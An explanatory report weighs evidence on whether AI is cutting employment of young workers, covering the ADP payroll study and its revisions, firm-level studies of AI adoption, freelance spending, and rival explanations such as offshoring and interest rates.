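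The pattern spans many occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but only 30% of the most exposed. It also holds on five measures of exposure other than β, which matters because exposure scores often disagree. On each one, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%.

Among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, the fall was about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. When states are grouped by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the workforce, the fall was steepest, at about 19%, in the group with the heaviest use. AI could explain this, but so could a slump in technology hiring, because heavy users of Claude probably cluster in states with many technology companies.

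### Fewer hires, not more separations

To find out how the gap arose, the team calculated annual hiring and separation rates for each combination of age and exposure:

hiring rate = hires over 12 months ÷ headcount at the start

The separation rate is calculated in the same way as the hiring rate, but with leavers in place of hires. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group and exposure level, consistent with the description of the labour market as "low-hiring, low-firing". The separation rate fell at least as much for young people in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed ones. The difference between these two groups came from hiring, where a gap opened after 2022.

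Unemployment data show much the same thing. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving their jobs any faster.

An employer replacing junior staff through attrition would hire fewer people, but a general slowdown could have a similar effect. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more workers in them start at 22 or later. Employment among 22 to 25-year-olds therefore depends more on new hiring in exposed occupations than in jobs such as warehouse work, where many people start at 18. If every employer cut hiring by the same percentage, employment in this age group could fall more in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it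 explains the whole gap, because they see a similar divergence among 18 to 21-year-olds and in occupations where few workers have degrees.

### Automated and complementary use

If AI is causing the fall in hiring, the fall should be largest where people use AI to do tasks for them. The team tested this with records of Claude conversations, which Anthropic sorts by how people use the model. Use counts as automation when someone hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, or keeps passing error messages back until a program works. It counts as complementary when someone improves a draft together with the model, asks for an explanation or has their own work checked.

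The team estimated how employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 varied with each kind of use, holding the other kind and the overall amount of use constant. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, for each additional standard deviation of use. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level. "Later data" combines three releases of Anthropic's figures from September 2025 to April 2026.

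| Age | Automation, March 2025 data | Automation, later data | Complementary use, March 2025 data | Complementary use, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | −8.4* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8* | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4* | +2.4* |
| 50+ | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4* |

The automation result is the study's best evidence that AI is involved. A general slump in office work would not obviously be worst where people delegate whole tasks to Claude, or among the youngest workers. The result for complementary use is weaker, with no clear relationship in either direction for young workers and small gains for people over 40.

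The classification is also rough. A programmer who pastes in error messages counts as automating the task, although they are still doing the job. Some conversations come from people outside the occupation, so a shop owner who asks Claude to draft a contract adds to the measured use for legal work. Because the usage data date from more than two years after ChatGPT's release, they may describe occupations that had already changed.

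Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. New graduates have much more codified than tacit knowledge. To test the idea, the team had a language model rate ADP's job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is no longer significant after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs. The result for older workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

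### Base pay

A fall in demand for young workers could reduce their pay as well as their employment, but the study found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Average pay can be misleading, because if a firm stops recruiting juniors, the average for its young staff can rise without anyone getting a raise. Those who remain have on average been there longer and earn more.

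The team therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, not just among the young. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. If employers were hiring fewer young people because too few were applying, they would probably have raised starting pay, so the lack of a clear relationship is mild evidence that the fall in hiring came from employers.

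The data cover base pay but leave out bonuses, commission, overtime and shares, which make up a larger part of earnings in many well-paid exposed occupations. A software company could have cut bonuses for junior staff without affecting these figures. Employers are also often slow to change wages, so an effect on pay may come later.

### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The study's headline figure has changed twice. The first version reported a relative decline of 13%, with data up to July 2025. The November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16%, with data up to September. The 2026 revision reports 19%. The first two figures measure something different from the third, so the three do not form a single series.

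The 13% and 16% figures come from a statistical model that compares exposed and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month. Suppose a struggling software company cuts its young staff by 20% in every occupation, while a growing delivery company increases its young staff by 10% in every occupation. Most of the software company's staff are in exposed jobs and most of the delivery company's are not, so a simple comparison of the two groups would show a large gap. The model would show no gap, because neither company treated exposed workers differently from its other staff.

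The 19% figure is the simple comparison, which does not adjust for what was happening at each firm. It compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three, whereas the model compares single fifths with the least exposed one. The simple measure already showed a 15% shortfall in July 2025, so the like-for-like increase over the following 11 months was 4 percentage points, not 6.

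Although the headline estimate has risen since 2025, the closest equivalent to the original estimate has fallen. For the revision, the team improved how it matches job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles. With the improved data and the original rules for selecting firms, the estimated decline by June 2026 is about 5% for the most exposed fifth, which is not statistically significant, and about 12% for the next fifth. With looser rules that admit more firms, the estimated declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are significant.

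Neither method is better for every purpose. The simple comparison describes what happened to young people's jobs at these firms, whatever the reason. The model removes the effects of problems that hit a whole firm, but it would also remove part of a real AI effect. If a call centre lost half its business to AI and cut every group of staff by the same proportion, the model would count the cuts as a firm-wide problem unrelated to AI.

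### Which firms are in the sample

Firms choose to buy ADP's services, so its clients are not a random selection of employers. According to ADP Research, the company's research arm, these clients tend to grow faster than businesses overall. The study's panel also contains few firms with under ten employees. It over-represents manufacturing and wholesale firms and under-represents shops, hotels and restaurants. Occupations highly exposed to AI make up a larger share of the panel than of the country's workforce, so the panel's totals probably give AI exposure too much weight.

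The panel includes only firms present in every month, which excludes those that closed. Its employment therefore grew faster than the economy's, rising by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all nonfarm payrolls. When firms that joined or left are included, employment fell by 3.7%, partly because ADP gains and loses clients. The payroll data alone therefore cannot establish that there was no broad job loss, but national figures support that finding. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers is similar in both samples.

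The panel also excludes every firm founded after January 2021. If young programmers have moved from established companies to start-ups, the panel would show a fall in their employment even though they still had jobs. This may not explain much of the gap, since research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggests start-ups built around AI employ fewer people, and more senior ones. But the ADP data can't settle the question, because even the version that includes entering and departing firms contains few small businesses.

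The original records are confidential, so outside researchers can't rerun the analysis on them. They can check the totals, because the Stanford lab publishes results for individual occupations. ADP also gives money to the lab and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) are more cautious than many reports of their work. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, they call the findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They think AI may play a meaningful role, mainly because the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is concentrated where AI automates tasks. However, they note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some differences between the groups predate ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They do not forecast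 whether it will keep growing.

### The Canaries Dashboard

In 2026 the Stanford lab and ADP Research turned the study into a monthly public indicator, the Canaries Dashboard. At launch, its sample had 25,000 firms and covered more than 730 occupations. The dashboard uses the same exposure scores and age bands as the study, but its sample is updated each month to include only firms with records for each of the past five years. A firm that closes or leaves ADP therefore also disappears from the figures for earlier months. Because published figures can change in this way, anyone testing the dashboard as an early warning needs a saved copy of each month's release.

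The table shows year-on-year changes in employment. The June figures come from ADP Research and the July figures from Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*.

| Workers | AI exposure | Year to June 2026 | Year to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | High | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages | Lowest | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| 22–25 | High | −4.3% | −3.0% |
| 22–25 | Lowest | No change | No change |

For young workers in highly exposed jobs, July was the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall, a run that began in October 2023. The length of the run is weaker evidence than it seems, because each reading covers 11 of the same 12 months as the one before, so a single sharp drop can keep the figure negative for a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also thinks factors other than AI probably caused the declines before 2024. The figure moved from −4.3% to −3.0% in a single month, so small changes in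 it mean little.

The gap now seems to be widening more slowly than at first. From November 2022 to spring 2026, employment of young workers fell by an average of 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed, a difference of nearly 6 percentage points. In the year to July 2026, the difference was 3 points. Much of that change came from the least exposed occupations, where employment of young workers had stopped growing.

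In the October 2026 update, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell faster for young women than for young men over the past year, but the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was smaller for women. Young men's employment fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and grew by 1.1% in the least exposed, a gap of 4.2 points. Young women's employment fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth and by 3.6% in the least exposed, a gap of 1.8 points. The least exposed fifth includes jobs such as cleaning, where AI can do very little of the work. Since women's employment fell there too, its faster fall in exposed jobs is not enough to show that AI affected women more.

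## Firms that adopt AI compared with firms that do not

ADP's payroll records show who works at a firm, but not whether the firm uses AI. Some researchers have data on AI use, so they can test more directly whether AI replaces workers. If it does, firms that adopt AI should cut more staff or hire less than firms that don't. Findings differ even on the direction of the effect. One study finds 12% more entry-level workers after firms adopt AI, and another finds 9% fewer.

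### What the comparison assumes

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which follows the same logic as the event studies of exposed occupations but compares firms. If a translation agency that adopts AI shrinks by 4% while an agency without AI grows by 4%, the estimated effect of AI is a loss of about 8% of staff.

This conclusion assumes that the researcher knows which agency uses AI, that the adopter would also have grown by 4% without it, and that the adopter's use of AI did not affect the other agency, for example by taking its customers. Chandar and Klein Teeselink question all three assumptions in *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026). According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the critique, researchers often measure adoption poorly, and firms adopt AI for reasons that may also affect their hiring. AI can also have general equilibrium effects, which reach other firms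 through prices, wages and competition. The comparison is also harder to interpret if a firm stops hiring because it expects to use AI later.

### Four measures of adoption

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, identify adopters by their spending on AI. Two of the three work at Ramp, the corporate-card company, and the other works at Revelio Labs, which compiles its workforce data from online professional profiles. A firm counts as an adopter once it has paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row. Of the 21,559 American firms in the study, 5,633 met that threshold. Heavy adopters are the third of adopters that spent the most per employee in those three months. They averaged about $34 per employee a month, compared with about $3 for light adopters.

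Job advertisements provide another measure of adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, searched 199 million American postings for terms related to generative AI, then used a language model to pick out those recruiting someone to build the technology into the firm's own work. By this measure, 10,433 of 281,111 firms had adopted AI by March 2025. Like Liu and Webber's measure based on AI skills, it misses firms that use AI without recruiting specialists, but it seems to identify firms that use AI more. From early 2021 to late 2024, the share of job descriptions on workers' own profiles that mentioned generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

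*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links two Danish surveys about chatbots to official records of hours and earnings. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. The linked data allow a comparison between employers that encourage staff to use chatbots and those that don't.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses records of which firms bought licences for GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. The 5,414 firms in the sample are mostly large, with about 8,300 employees on average, and together employ 38% of American programmers.

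| Study | Sign of adoption | Comparison group | Total employment | Junior jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues, heavy adopters | AI spending | Heavy adopters that had not yet started | 10.2% higher | 12.0% higher |
| Kharazian and colleagues, light adopters | AI spending | Light adopters that had not yet started | No clear change (−0.6%) | No clear change (−1.7%) |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Advertisement for an AI specialist | Firms with no such advertisement | Senior jobs show no break in trend | About 9% lower |
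| Humlum and Vestergaard | Use of chatbots and employers' encouragement | Workers and workplaces without them | No effect above 2% on hours or earnings | No effect |
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licence | Firms whose contract review came later | No clear change in technical staff | Hiring of junior software engineers about 40% lower |

Errors in measuring which firms use AI usually make AI's effect look smaller. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10% wherever firms use it, and 40% of the firms that a study counts as non-adopters use it too. For every 100 juniors they would have employed without AI, adopters employ 90 and the supposed non-adopters average 96, so the measured gap is only about 6%. If the errors are unrelated to how fast firms grow, they can shrink the gap but can't turn a loss of junior jobs into a gain, so the conflict between the 12% rise and the 9% fall must have another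 cause. The employment data are unlikely to be the cause, because both studies take their headcounts and their definition of a junior job from Revelio.

### Growth at heavy spenders

Firms that adopted AI in the Ramp data were already growing faster than those that did not. In the year before adoption, headcount grew by 8.9% at the median heavy adopter and 5.4% at the median light adopter. The median firm that never adopted grew by 1.6% in 2024. About 34% of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with 9.5% of non-adopters. If those growth rates continued, heavy adopters' headcount would rise by about 15% relative to non-adopters' in two years, even if AI had no effect (1.089² ÷ 1.016² ≈ 1.15).

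Kharazian and colleagues compare firms that adopted AI with firms that adopted it later, using only the months before the later adopters started. They do this separately for heavy and light adopters and allow for differences between sectors. Over the first two years after adoption, headcount at heavy adopters was on average 10.2% higher than expected from the comparison.

This approach removes lasting differences between firms that want AI and firms that don't. But it assumes that when a firm adopts AI is unrelated to whether it was already about to grow. This is doubtful, because a start-up that has just raised money may hire ten people and buy AI subscriptions in the same quarter. Heavy adopters' headcount also differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months tested before adoption, while chance alone would produce about one such month at most.

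The estimated gain is also very large for the money spent, reaching about 32% after 18 months at firms that averaged 27 employees. At an initial $34 per employee, a firm of that size would have spent about $900 a month on AI. Some of these firms may have found very profitable uses for it, but the spending is so small that it is more plausibly a sign of a firm's expansion than the cause. The gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media companies.

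Firms drop out of the sample in any month they have fewer than five staff or spend less than $5,000 through Ramp. If heavy adopters failed more often than the comparison firms, the surviving firms would make AI look better for jobs than it was.

The paper concludes that its results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss" and advises young people to choose employers that use AI. Ramp and Revelio both sell to businesses and have some commercial interest in an optimistic result. The data show that many firms can adopt AI and keep hiring, but they are weak evidence that AI caused the hiring.

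### Junior jobs at firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger find that junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Junior employment fell because adopters hired fewer juniors, as in the ADP data, even though fewer of their juniors left. The decline in junior employment was steeper in occupations with high AI exposure. Tasks that AI can do appeared somewhat less often in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs.

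Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall before most of them had adopted AI by the study's own measure, which is advertising for an AI specialist. Only about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the start of 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to automate junior work and slowed their hiring in advance. They add that the decline may be temporary if firms overestimated what AI could soon do.

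A second test provides better evidence that adoption matters, and its results are harder to explain by anticipation. Hosseini and Lichtinger align firms by the date of their first advertisement for a specialist. Junior employment shows no significant difference in the eight quarters before the advertisement, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after eight. If firms had stopped hiring in anticipation, the fall should have begun before the advertisement, though an early fall may have been too small to detect. A single economy-wide shock would not produce declines timed to each firm's own advertisement.

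Adopters in this study are also much larger than non-adopters, averaging 546 employees compared with 108. Just over half are in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of non-adopters. The strictest version of the analysis controls for anything that affected a whole firm, or all junior staff in an industry, but it cannot control for a shock that fell mainly on juniors at the kind of firm that recruits AI specialists, such as a software company that hired too many graduates in 2021.

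The type of firm may explain part of the conflict with the Ramp study. The study's heavy adopters are mostly small, fast-growing companies. The entry-level share of the workforce fell by 0.5 percentage points at its light adopters, which average 193 employees and so are more like Hosseini and Lichtinger's firms. AI adoption could therefore accompany growth at start-ups but less junior hiring at larger employers.

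### Employers' encouragement in Denmark

The Danish evidence points to no effect in either direction. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out changes in hours or earnings larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs and at workplaces that had invested heavily in chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, again found no effect, although by then most employers in exposed occupations had launched chatbot initiatives and many workers had new AI-related tasks. The Danish studies use official records, so they avoid a weakness of the three American studies, which all depend on people keeping their online profiles up to date.

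In Denmark, as in the ADP data, young workers in exposed occupations have fared worse than older ones. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard find that changes at individual firms are unrelated to whether the employer encourages AI use. If AI were the cause, young workers should fare even worse at firms that encourage its use. This is a serious objection to attributing the age pattern to AI.

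But encouragement is a poor way to separate users from non-users, because people also use chatbots without it. Suppose 80% of staff use them at workplaces that encourage it and 50% do elsewhere. The comparison then measures the effect of only a 30-percentage-point difference in use, which is less than a third of the effect of going from no users to everyone. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also closer to complementing their work than to replacing it, because an employer that planned to hand a whole task to software would not need to encourage staff to use it.

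### Copilot and the dates of contract reviews

A fairer comparison needs firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their growth. Raymond and Dillon used the dates of large companies' contract reviews with GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and managing code, which every firm in their study already used. Microsoft launched the version of Copilot for large companies in January 2023. Buying it required approval from lawyers, security staff and budget holders, and a contract review brought these people together anyway. The review dates were set before Copilot went on sale, so a firm's date should have had little to do with its hiring plans.

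A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and their monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole reduction happened at the fifth or so of firms that adopted because of the review. The reduction at those firms must then have been about five times as large as the average. The calculation, which uses logarithms, is:

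−0.079 ÷ 0.193 ≈ −0.41, or about 34% fewer hires a month

In quarterly data, hiring at adopters fell by 29%, with a margin of error from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The average fall across all reviewed firms is statistically significant, so the evidence that hiring fell is stronger than the evidence on how much it fell at adopters.

The study found no clear change in separations. Technical headcount across reviewed firms was 1.6% lower, a difference that is not statistically significant but is about what the lower hiring would produce in a year. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Junior hiring did not fall in technical jobs that involve less coding, which is evidence against a general freeze on technical recruitment as the cause.

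Raymond and Dillon also checked whether reviews coincide with budget cuts. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants. Larger firms were more likely to be reviewed early, but controlling for size barely changed the results. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the study's design leaves little room to choose a convenient comparison group.

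Simpler comparisons of the same data can give opposite answers. When Raymond and Dillon compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after November 2022, adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the others, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. Much of both differences comes from 2021, when the eventual adopters hired unusually large numbers of people. Their hiring later returned to normal, which looks like a cut, but their headcount stayed higher because those recruits remained on the payroll. Hiring also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot, from an average of 2.7% of headcount a month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

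This does not settle the dispute over junior jobs, because the studies by Kharazian and colleagues and by Hosseini and Lichtinger both measure headcount. But for large employers, the Copilot study supports Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that firms adjust by recruiting fewer juniors. The Copilot study covers only programming work, and its data end in June 2025. Copilot then mainly suggested code and answered questions about it, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of newer agents that can complete whole tasks.

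### Spending on freelancers

A firm can stop using freelancers faster than it can cut staff, so a fall in freelance spending might be an early sign that AI is replacing workers. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, followed Ramp customers that had paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022. More than half of these firms spent nothing on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2025. From the end of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%.

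To test whether the two trends are connected, Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers just before ChatGPT's release. By the third quarter of 2025, the group that had relied on freelancers most had cut that share by 15 percentage points more than the group that had relied on them least, and had raised the share it spent on AI by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that these firms spent an extra three cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, although the rounded figures imply about five cents (0.8 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.05). In a group that relied on freelancers less, the estimate was 30 cents.

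Three cents is probably too low an estimate of what firms spent on AI to replace a dollar of human work. The ratio assumes that AI caused the whole fall in freelance spending. If AI caused only a third of it, firms spent nine cents on AI for each dollar of work it replaced. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because Stevens grouped firms by their spending in a single quarter. The top group would include firms that had a large freelance project under way, and their spending would normally drop once it finished. Stevens also notes that this group's freelance spending had been significantly higher at the end of 2021, a possible pre-trend. The AI figure also leaves out Google and Microsoft, so it understates what firms spent.

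Evidence from the marketplaces makes some substitution likely. Research that Stevens cites found that demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as machine-learning programming held steady or grew.

A firm's headcount does not include freelancers, so the finding is compatible with growth at AI adopters. A marketing firm might replace three freelance writers with one employee who produces the same copy with AI. Its headcount would rise by one, although three people had lost work.

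### Losses in some jobs and growth in others

Adopters can also cut some jobs and expand others. Hampole and colleagues (2025) identified firms' AI projects from workers' CVs and matched each project to the tasks it affected. They found that from 2010 to 2023, greater exposure to AI was associated with lower demand for labour, but firms became more productive and expanded employment elsewhere. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, total headcount therefore changed little. To reduce selection bias, Hampole and colleagues used firms' past recruitment from particular universities to predict which would invest in AI. Most of the period came before generative AI, so the same balance may not hold now.

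European studies also find little effect on total employment. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% with no loss of jobs at the firm. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of Italian firms, finds that adopters added white-collar jobs and cut blue-collar ones, with no detectable change in total employment. Exposure scores for language models would suggest the reverse, since they rate office work as more exposed than manual work. Adopters may already have been moving towards office work, or may be using AI other than language models.

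Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adopters' productivity rose by 4% with no loss of jobs. If so, adopters must be producing about 4% more, and they may have taken some of that business from other firms.

### Jobs at rival firms

Suppose two translation agencies each employ 100 translators, who produce 10 pages a day each. One adopts AI, which raises output per translator to 12.5 pages, and cuts its prices. It takes 500 pages a day from its rival, so it now produces 1,500 pages and the rival 500:

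- The adopter needs 1,500 ÷ 12.5 = 120 translators.
- The rival needs 500 ÷ 10 = 50 translators.

Suppose two firms each employ 100 translators and only one adopts AI. Employment then rises by 20% at the adopter and falls by half at its rival. The total number of translators falls from 200 to 170, but a comparison of the two firms would make AI look very good for jobs.

As with the ADP comparison of occupations, the gap can also exaggerate job losses if the comparison group hires the people who are shut out. If each agency would normally employ 50 juniors, but 10 of those the adopter would have employed work for its rival instead, the adopter has 40 and the rival 60. The adopter then has a third fewer juniors than its rival, although the two together still employ 100.

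None of these studies measures how many jobs adopters' rivals gained or lost. Kharazian and colleagues compare firms within the same sector, so the growth they report could include business taken from competitors. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that such shifts could make AI's effect on the whole market worse than its effect on adopters. They also note that graduates whom large adopters turn away may find work at smaller employers or in other technical jobs.

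Counting jobs across a whole industry would capture gains and losses at both adopters and their rivals. Liu and Webber's industry estimates do this for job postings, but they are too imprecise to detect a modest fall. An industry count would also miss workers who find jobs in another industry, and it would again be difficult to separate the effect of AI from everything else that happened to the industry at the same time.

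## Offshoring, interest rates and other rival explanations

Employers of office workers faced several changes besides AI after 2020. Many companies let staff work from home or expanded their offices in India. Interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies that had hired too many people stopped recruiting. Any of these changes could reduce young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations even if no firm used AI. But their effects should start at different times and fall on different jobs and age groups, so researchers can test each explanation against the data.

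### Offshoring and outsourcing

Offshoring means moving work to another country, and outsourcing means paying another firm to do it, at home or abroad. Either can remove a job from a firm's domestic payroll while its sales stay the same, as also happens when AI takes over the work.

The table shows how the accounts of an American insurer would change if it closed a department of 100 claims clerks and replaced them in one of three ways.

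| Replacement for the clerks | US staff | Staff abroad | Spending on contractors | Revenue per employee, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own office in India | −100 | +100 | No change | No change |
| An Indian contractor | −100 | No change | Higher | Higher |
| AI | −100 | No change | No change | Higher |

Headcount by country would show whether an insurer had moved work to its own office in India, and spending on outside services would show whether it had moved work to a contractor. Few companies publish either figure in enough detail, so researchers estimate headcount by country from online professional profiles.

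Revelio Labs' *AI Enthusiasm Is Driving a Jobless Stock Market Boom* (2026) reports that US employment at S&P 500 companies has fallen since the start of 2023. It says this is "not a story about outsourcing" because the same companies' global employment grew very little. If "global" means jobs outside the United States, these companies did little offshoring to their own offices. If it includes American jobs, employment abroad must have grown by more than US employment fell, which suggests that they did offshore work. On either reading, the count leaves out people who work for contractors, so it can't rule out outsourcing.

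As another test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the occupations in their ADP payroll data by whether people could do them from home. Among the jobs that had to be done on site, young workers' employment still grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. The more exposed on-site jobs include bank tellers, receptionists, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks.

This is evidence that offshoring is not the whole explanation, but the test has weaknesses. Few on-site occupations are in the most exposed fifth, so the team had to combine the top two fifths. The classification also counts bookkeeping as on-site work, although firms have long sent it abroad.

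The ADP finding that young workers' employment fell through reduced hiring doesn't rule out offshoring either. A firm that offshores by closing a department will have more separations, but a firm can also move work abroad gradually by recruiting in India whenever someone at home leaves.

### Hiring in India

Many multinationals own offices in India, called global capability centres, that do work such as software development and accounting. Business Today's *At 5.1 lakh jobs, India's Global Capability Centre hiring boom* (2026) described the centres' biggest year of hiring, with 510,000 jobs. Less than three months later, Business Today's *AI changes the GCC playbook in India* (2026) reported that the centres were cutting staff and investing in AI, and that up to 30,000 roles could be lost.

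Most of India's global capability centres (GCCs) still expect to grow or stay the same size. A survey by the recruitment company Taggd and the Confederation of Indian Industry found that 52% planned to increase their workforce in the fiscal year to March 2027, 22% expected no change and 26% expected cuts (IANS, *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27*, 2026).

Hiring figures overstate how much work is moving to India. In the same survey, 32% of the centres' external recruits came from other centres, and these moves count as hires without adding jobs. Another 41% came from Indian IT services companies. Some of those moves may reflect multinationals bringing outsourced work into their own offices, which need not affect their American staff.

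The centres are also mainly hiring people with experience. IANS's *Role-adjacent reskilling emerges as key AI talent strategy for India GCCs* (2026) reports an estimate by the staffing firm Quess that 56% of hiring demand from April to June 2026 was for people with 4 to 12 years' experience. In the Taggd survey, people with no experience made up 16% of expected hiring. Companies therefore seem unlikely to be mainly moving entry-level jobs from American to Indian graduates, though they could give the same tasks to more experienced people in India if their pay was low enough.

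There is some evidence that companies will offshore more jobs. New India Abroad's *Big tech to shift more jobs to India in 2026 amid layoffs* reports a survey of 2,392 American and Indian professionals by Blind, an anonymous app for employees. About 52% said their companies planned to hire more in India in 2026, but many respondents probably had no part in planning recruitment. None of these sources shows how many American jobs have moved.

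AI and offshoring can also act together. Suppose an American company employs 100 bookkeepers, and AI lets 60 people in India do their work. American payroll data would show 100 jobs lost, although 60 of them moved and only 40 disappeared. If the move was worthwhile only because AI had simplified the work, AI is part of the reason for all 100 losses.

AI can also replace workers whose jobs companies moved abroad years ago, without changing American payrolls. According to ThePrint, economists at the bank Nomura counted 83,100 AI-related hires and 31,921 layoffs and departures in India, and most of the job losses were in support teams that chatbots had replaced. The totals are unreliable because they come from 69 anecdotes in news reports, as The Next Web's *In India, AI is creating more jobs than it destroys, Nomura finds* points out.

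Indian contractors' revenue is also becoming a poorer guide to how many people they employ. According to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*, they are moving from charging per employee to charging for results. An American firm's spending on contractors could therefore rise even if the contractors hired nobody.

### The controls in the ADP study

The ADP study tests several of the other explanations in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among 22 to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. They then added controls, which in effect compare occupations that are similar in some other way, such as how many of their job advertisements offer remote work. If the gap in growth shrinks, that characteristic may explain part of it.

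The table gives the gap in percentage points. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level. The team prefers the sample that starts in 2018 because it includes the period before the pandemic.

| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9* | −19.3* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8* | −17.4* |
| Remote work | −15.2* | −18.5* |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
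| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Of the three controls, only education changes the gap much. With all three included, the gap in the preferred sample is no longer statistically significant. However, the margin of error runs from a shortfall of 19 points to a gain of 3, so the data are compatible with both no gap and the original 18 points. The controls also depend on how well each factor is measured, which is a particular problem for interest rates.

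### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what investors will pay for profits that are years away. Firms that depend on outside money hire less in response. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points from March 2022 to the summer of 2023. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period.

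Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the rise in interest rates explains the fall in young people's employment better than AI does. About 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Job postings for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

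Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires nobody for a year, and nobody leaves early, the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them. The 22 to 25 age group shrinks by a quarter, while older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. This could explain the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, which they infer from the early fall in postings.

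If interest rates were the main cause, hiring should have started to fall in spring 2022 and recovered after rates came down. It should also have fallen in rate-sensitive work that AI can't do, such as construction. Controlling for interest rates in the ADP data barely changes the gap between AI-exposed and other occupations, and the gap appears among both the more and the less rate-sensitive occupations. By the study's measure, AI-exposed occupations are on average less rate-sensitive than others.

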